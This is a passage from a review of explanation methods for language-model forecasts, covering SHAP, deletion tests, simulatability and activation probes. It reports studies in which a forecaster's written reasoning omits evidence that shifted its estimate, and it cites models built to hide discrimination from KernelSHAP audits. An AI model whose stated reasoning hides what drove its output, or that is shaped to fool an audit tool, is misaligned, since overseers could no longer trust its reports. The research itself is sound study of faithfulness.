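The model's stated reasons could be accurate and the surrogate wrong, because the logistic regression assumes that a two-level lead counts exactly twice as much as a one-level lead and that attributes don't interact. Freedman and Toni therefore fitted two other surrogates to the same choices. One gives one-level and two-level leads separate effects. The other estimates a probability for each combination of leads, which allows interactions, and falls back on the separate-effects surrogate where data are scarce.

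| Surrogate | Agreement on the choice | Agreement on the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Separate effects for one and two levels | 80.5% | 60.9% |
| One probability per combination | 80.6% | 60.5% |

On the three main themes, any two of these surrogates agreed on the decisive attribute in at least 92.9% of cases, so the simple equation is not the main cause of the mismatch. Much of the surrogates' remaining error probably comes from noise in the choices. When Freedman and Toni varied the order of the attributes and the labels and repeated each prompt, two responses to the same problem gave the same option only 73.3% of the time. At that rate, no surrogate that ignores the presentation could predict more than about 84% of choices.

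A better reply is that many problems have no single decisive attribute. The model's stated attribute differed from the surrogate's 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Part of this drop may come from pairs in which only one attribute favours the chosen option, since the gap tends to be large there and the match is easy.

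Removal tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the surrogate's fit. In three combinations of model and theme, Freedman and Toni found 314 cases where the stated and fitted attributes differed. They then either deleted one of the two attributes or set it to "medium" for both options, and asked the model to choose again.

| Change to the problem | Choice changed, surrogate's attribute | Choice changed, named attribute |
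|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to "medium" for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Changing the surrogate's attribute changed the choice far more often than changing the named attributes did. Deleting an attribute and setting it to "medium" gave similar results, so a gap in the text can't explain the difference. Some choices would have changed on a repeat anyway, but that affects both columns. This is good evidence that the surrogate's attribute has more effect on the choice, but weaker evidence about what the model considered, because changing the named attributes also changed the choice in about a third of cases.

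Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. These scores gave more repeatable answers than the direct question did, but they matched the surrogate's attribute equally often (61.3%), so a repeatable explanation is not necessarily accurate.

### Deleting the sentences that an explanation selects

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. A common test is to delete the text that the explanation marks as important and measure how much the output changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* applies this test to models that read classroom transcripts and rate the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7.

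The researchers trained eight small scoring models, such as BERT, on human ratings and computed each model's SHAP values for the transcript sentences. They also asked nine large language models to rate the transcripts and, in a separate prompt, to list the ten most influential sentences. They deleted the top ten sentences one by one, rescored the transcript after each deletion and compared the results with those from random deletions of similar length.

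| Model that scores the transcript | Source of the ranking | Average drop per selected sentence | Average drop per random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | Its own list | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own list | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | Its own list | 0.003 | 0.002 |

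These effects are small. Even for Qwen3 235B, deleting all ten sentences lowered the rating by only about 0.4 points. Averaged over all the models tested, the drop per sentence was 0.018 with SHAP and 0.017 with the language models' own lists, so SHAP had almost no advantage in this comparison.

The paper's main evidence for SHAP comes from testing each method's sentence rankings on the other's models. When the researchers deleted the sentences selected by the language models and rescored the transcripts with the small models, the ratings changed much less than when they deleted the sentences selected by SHAP. When they rescored with the language models instead, deleting the top SHAP sentence often changed the rating a lot, and later deletions added little. The researchers conclude that SHAP is more faithful and transfers better between models.

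That conclusion seems too strong for language models. The researchers never computed SHAP values for them, so they did not compare SHAP with a stated reason for the same model's rating. Qwen's list of important sentences was not meant to explain BERT. The lists also came from a separate prompt, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it gives a number.

The measure is flawed because it averages signed changes, which can cancel out. After ten deletions, it equals a tenth of the total change. If five deletions each raise the rating by 0.2 and five each lower it by 0.2, the average is zero, although every sentence affected the rating. Forecasting questions usually contain facts on both sides, so an analyst should also record the absolute change from each deletion.

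Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. SHAP measures how the output changes when parts of the input are missing, and the test then measures nearly the same thing. If deleting a sentence makes the text confusing, that sentence can get a high SHAP value and its removal can have a large effect in the test, even if the model never used its content. The researchers acknowledge that deletion disrupts the conversation and may affect language models more than the small models.

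A correct rationale can still fail a test that deletes the evidence it cites and checks whether the estimate changes. If the rationale cites a minister's resignation and the question reports it twice, deleting one report doesn't change the estimate, so the rationale appears to be false. A rationale can also cite knowledge that isn't in the prompt, such as how often governments fall within a year, which leaves nothing to delete.

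### Predicting the model's next answer

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property called simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses this test to compare attributions with rationales. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one.

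The attributions came from MExGen, a method that changes parts of the input and observes the output, which Hong and Roth describe as a form of SHAP. A fixed template turned the top-ranked part into a sentence. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, the share of exactly correct predictions changed by these amounts, averaged over the three models:

| Explanation given to the judge | Change in correct predictions (points) |
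|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +21.5 |
| Top-ranked sentence | +13.8 |
| Top-ranked sentence and its top words | +8.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rephrased by a language model | +2.1 |
| Top-ranked words | −0.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge most for each of the three models. With a second judge, DeepSeek-R1, the main types of explanation ranked in the same order for one model's answers. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the original ones, and only step-by-step reasoning consistently made the imitations more accurate.

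Much of this benefit probably comes from information about the passage. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included a fact that would help anyone answer the question, which is that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The judge then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers, to separate information about the task from information specific to the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit wasn't specific to Llama. Hong and Roth also conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task.

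The scores for attributions also depend on presentation. Adding the top words to the top sentence gave the judge more information about the attribution, but the gain fell from 13.8 to 8.6 points. A low score can therefore mean that the judge used the explanation poorly, rather than that the explanation was wrong.

These results don't contradict the classroom study, because deletion tests whether the selected text affects the output for one input, while simulatability tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the output for another. The explanation "Parties that lead five weeks before a vote usually win" could help a reader predict many of a model's election forecasts, even if the model produced them in some other way. An attribution of +35 to a poll lead could be exactly right for one question but reveal little about how the model would treat a lead a year before the vote.

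An analyst could show a judge either the SHAP values or the rationale for one forecasting question and ask it to predict what the model's estimate would be if the question's deadline changed. A second judge should make the same prediction using another model's rationale for that question. Only the difference in accuracy between the two judges would count as information about the model itself.

### Forecasts before and after the written reasoning

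*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained for forecasting, on questions that usually come with several news articles. The model writes its reasoning, then a short answer such as a name or a place, and then a probability that the answer is correct. This differs slightly from estimating the probability of a fixed event, because the answer can change.

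Sarfati and colleagues tested how the 32-billion-parameter version of the model would answer without reasoning by giving it an empty reasoning section and making it answer at once. This forced answer matched the most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from another news source. The stated probabilities were also very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over the main questions and no systematic shift. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model gave the correct answer after reasoning 4% of the time and the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

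This is good evidence that the model can usually reach its answer and confidence without writing any reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the reasoning it does write. A person's considered judgement can also match their first impression, even if a good objection would have changed their mind. A more direct test would be to replace a reason in the middle of the model's written reasoning with its opposite, let the model continue, and see whether its probability estimate changes accordingly.

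The forced answer differed from the usual one on a third of the main questions. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because free runs also often disagree with one another. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the researchers increased the sampling randomness.

The paper's other evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). These probes predict whether the final answer will be correct. Their AUROC was about 0.76 on activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and roughly the same on activations from late in the response.

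That result is consistent with an early decision but doesn't establish it, and the forced answers are better evidence. The 8-billion-parameter version was right on at least 86% of questions whose articles mentioned the correct answer, and on only about 30% of the others. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles seem to contain an answer, even if the model had not yet chosen one.

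Probes come closer to supporting the third claim than SHAP does because they read the network's internal state. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. To show that an internal computation produced the estimate, researchers would have to change the activations and observe the effect.

### Whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning changes when the evidence does. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions, 1,303 removals in all, and averaged the stated probability over three responses with and without the article. Changes in the probability correlated only weakly with changes in the wording of the reasoning (Spearman correlation 0.215). In 460 cases the probability moved by more than 5 points, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally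 does between repeated responses.

They interpret those 107 cases as hidden influence, but noise could explain many of them. The 8-billion-parameter forecaster they used here is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B, whose single answers had a standard deviation of about 8 points in Jhang's experiment. With three responses on each side, that much noise would move the average by more than 5 points in 44% of cases, even if the article had no effect. The average actually moved that much in 35% of cases, or 460 in total. The forecaster may be steadier than Qwen3-8B, but a standard deviation of 6.6 points would be enough to produce all 460.

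Across these removals and a second experiment, a probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of cases. It did so in 78.5% of the 107 cases. Sarfati and colleagues therefore call the probe a lie detector. The agreement doesn't rule out noise, because a probe applied to the same responses would also detect chance differences between them. Generating new responses for the same 107 cases would show how many of the shifts are real.

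The second experiment added one invented, misleading article to each of 489 questions. In 81.2% of cases, the model's forecast moved towards the false evidence and its written reasoning mentioned the article. In another 14.7%, the reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast did not move towards it. The forecast moved towards the false evidence without a mention of the article in only 2.5%. The reasoning therefore usually disclosed a prominent false source, which helps when checking a forecast, but it may not accurately report how much that source affected the forecast.

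Analysts can reasonably treat rationales as a source of hypotheses. If the deadline was decisive according to a model's rationale, the analyst can change the deadline and see whether the estimate moves.

### Objections to exact Shapley values

Some critics argue that Shapley values can mislead even when the model is deterministic and the calculation is exact. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that conditional SHAP can credit features the model ignores, while interventional SHAP can test the model on feature combinations that never occur. They cite an experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved fairly on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

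Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values are uninformative for some models with interactions, such as one that multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero. If either feature is absent, the average output is zero, so the two features always share the output equally. With values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, the same as if both values were 1.

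An equal split seems reasonable if neither feature has any effect alone, just as it would for two approvals that a bill needs in order to pass. The split is misleading only if the reader takes it as a measure of how large each feature is, or of what would happen if one changed slightly.

Kumar and colleagues also show that a positive SHAP value doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Their example is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a SHAP value of +2. But 2 is the maximum output, so any change in x would lower the output.

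Defenders of Shapley values accept much of this and try to make the question each explanation answers more precise. Merrick and Taly prefer the interventional version and treat each explanation as a comparison with a stated reference, such as "why 60% rather than the estimate for a deadline two years away?" Frye and colleagues give up the symmetry axiom. If one feature is known to cause another, they average only over feature orders in which the cause comes first, so an effect that adds no information beyond its cause gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues reply that the results then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

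For forecasting questions, the first defence works fairly well, because an analyst with a few hand-picked facts can choose reference values that keep every coalition plausible. Interactions remain a problem, but the analyst can see them in the coalition estimates. The second defence is harder to apply, because it is often unclear whether a poll lead causes donations, donations cause the lead, or both.

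A more radical objection is that Shapley values can misrepresent which features are relevant to a prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. By this definition, an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one can get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem partly to coalitions that the calculation should not count.

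In a simple example, a bill passes if either of two committees approves it, and each committee is equally likely to approve or reject it. The first rejects it and the second approves it, so the bill passes. The second committee's approval guarantees this, so the first committee's vote is irrelevant under the definition. But the first vote's Shapley value is −1/8, because a rejection lowers the chance of passage when the second vote is unknown. The second vote's value is +3/8, and the two values sum to 1/4, the rise in the probability of passage from 3/4 to 1.

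The negative value is misleading for someone who wants to know what guaranteed the result, but it is a reasonable measure of average effects. This objection is weaker for probability estimates, because few facts guarantee that a language model will return exactly 60%.

*The Attribution Impossibility* has a narrower scope. Its main theorem requires only the Rashomon property, meaning that several models fit about equally well but rely on different features. This is a serious problem for surrogates with correlated features, but a direct attribution explains one fixed language model, so the analyst does not have to choose among models.

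### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a wide class of attribution methods including SHAP, no rule for inferring a model's behavior near a particular input from the attributions alone can guarantee better results than random guessing. This applies, for example, to inferring whether the output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly, or whether it would change at all.

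The result applies to methods that are complete (another name for efficient) and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

An example with one varying feature shows why the result holds. Suppose every version of the question includes the poll lead, and only the deadline varies. The estimate is 60% with a deadline of five weeks and 85% with a deadline of two years, so the deadline's SHAP value must be −25 points by completeness. That value depends only on those two estimates. It would be the same whether the estimate for six weeks was 62% or 55%, so a reader can't infer from it that one more week would raise the estimate.

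The theorem has three important conditions:

- The feature can take many values near the one in question, and the baseline includes values further away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine almost any behaviour near the input with different behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks can.
- The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including the worst case.

Linear models are exempt because they behave the same way near an input as everywhere else. A linear surrogate's SHAP values therefore show how its own predictions change, but they may not show how the language model's do. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average over models, both in theory and on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't limited to rare worst cases.

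A similar problem affects features that are only present or absent, which the theorem doesn't directly cover because they have no nearby values. Such a feature can have a SHAP value of zero even when it affects the model's estimate. Suppose the only two features are a poll lead and a leaked letter, and the letter raises the estimate by 10 points when it is added first but lowers it by 10 when it is added after the poll lead. The letter's SHAP value is the average of these effects, which is zero, yet removing the letter from the full question would raise the estimate by 10 points.

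Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. For direct attribution with a few features, the analyst has already done much of this work. The stored coalition answers include the estimate for the question with only the letter removed, which shows the effect of removing it without any averaging. Answering a question about a six-week deadline takes only a few more calls.
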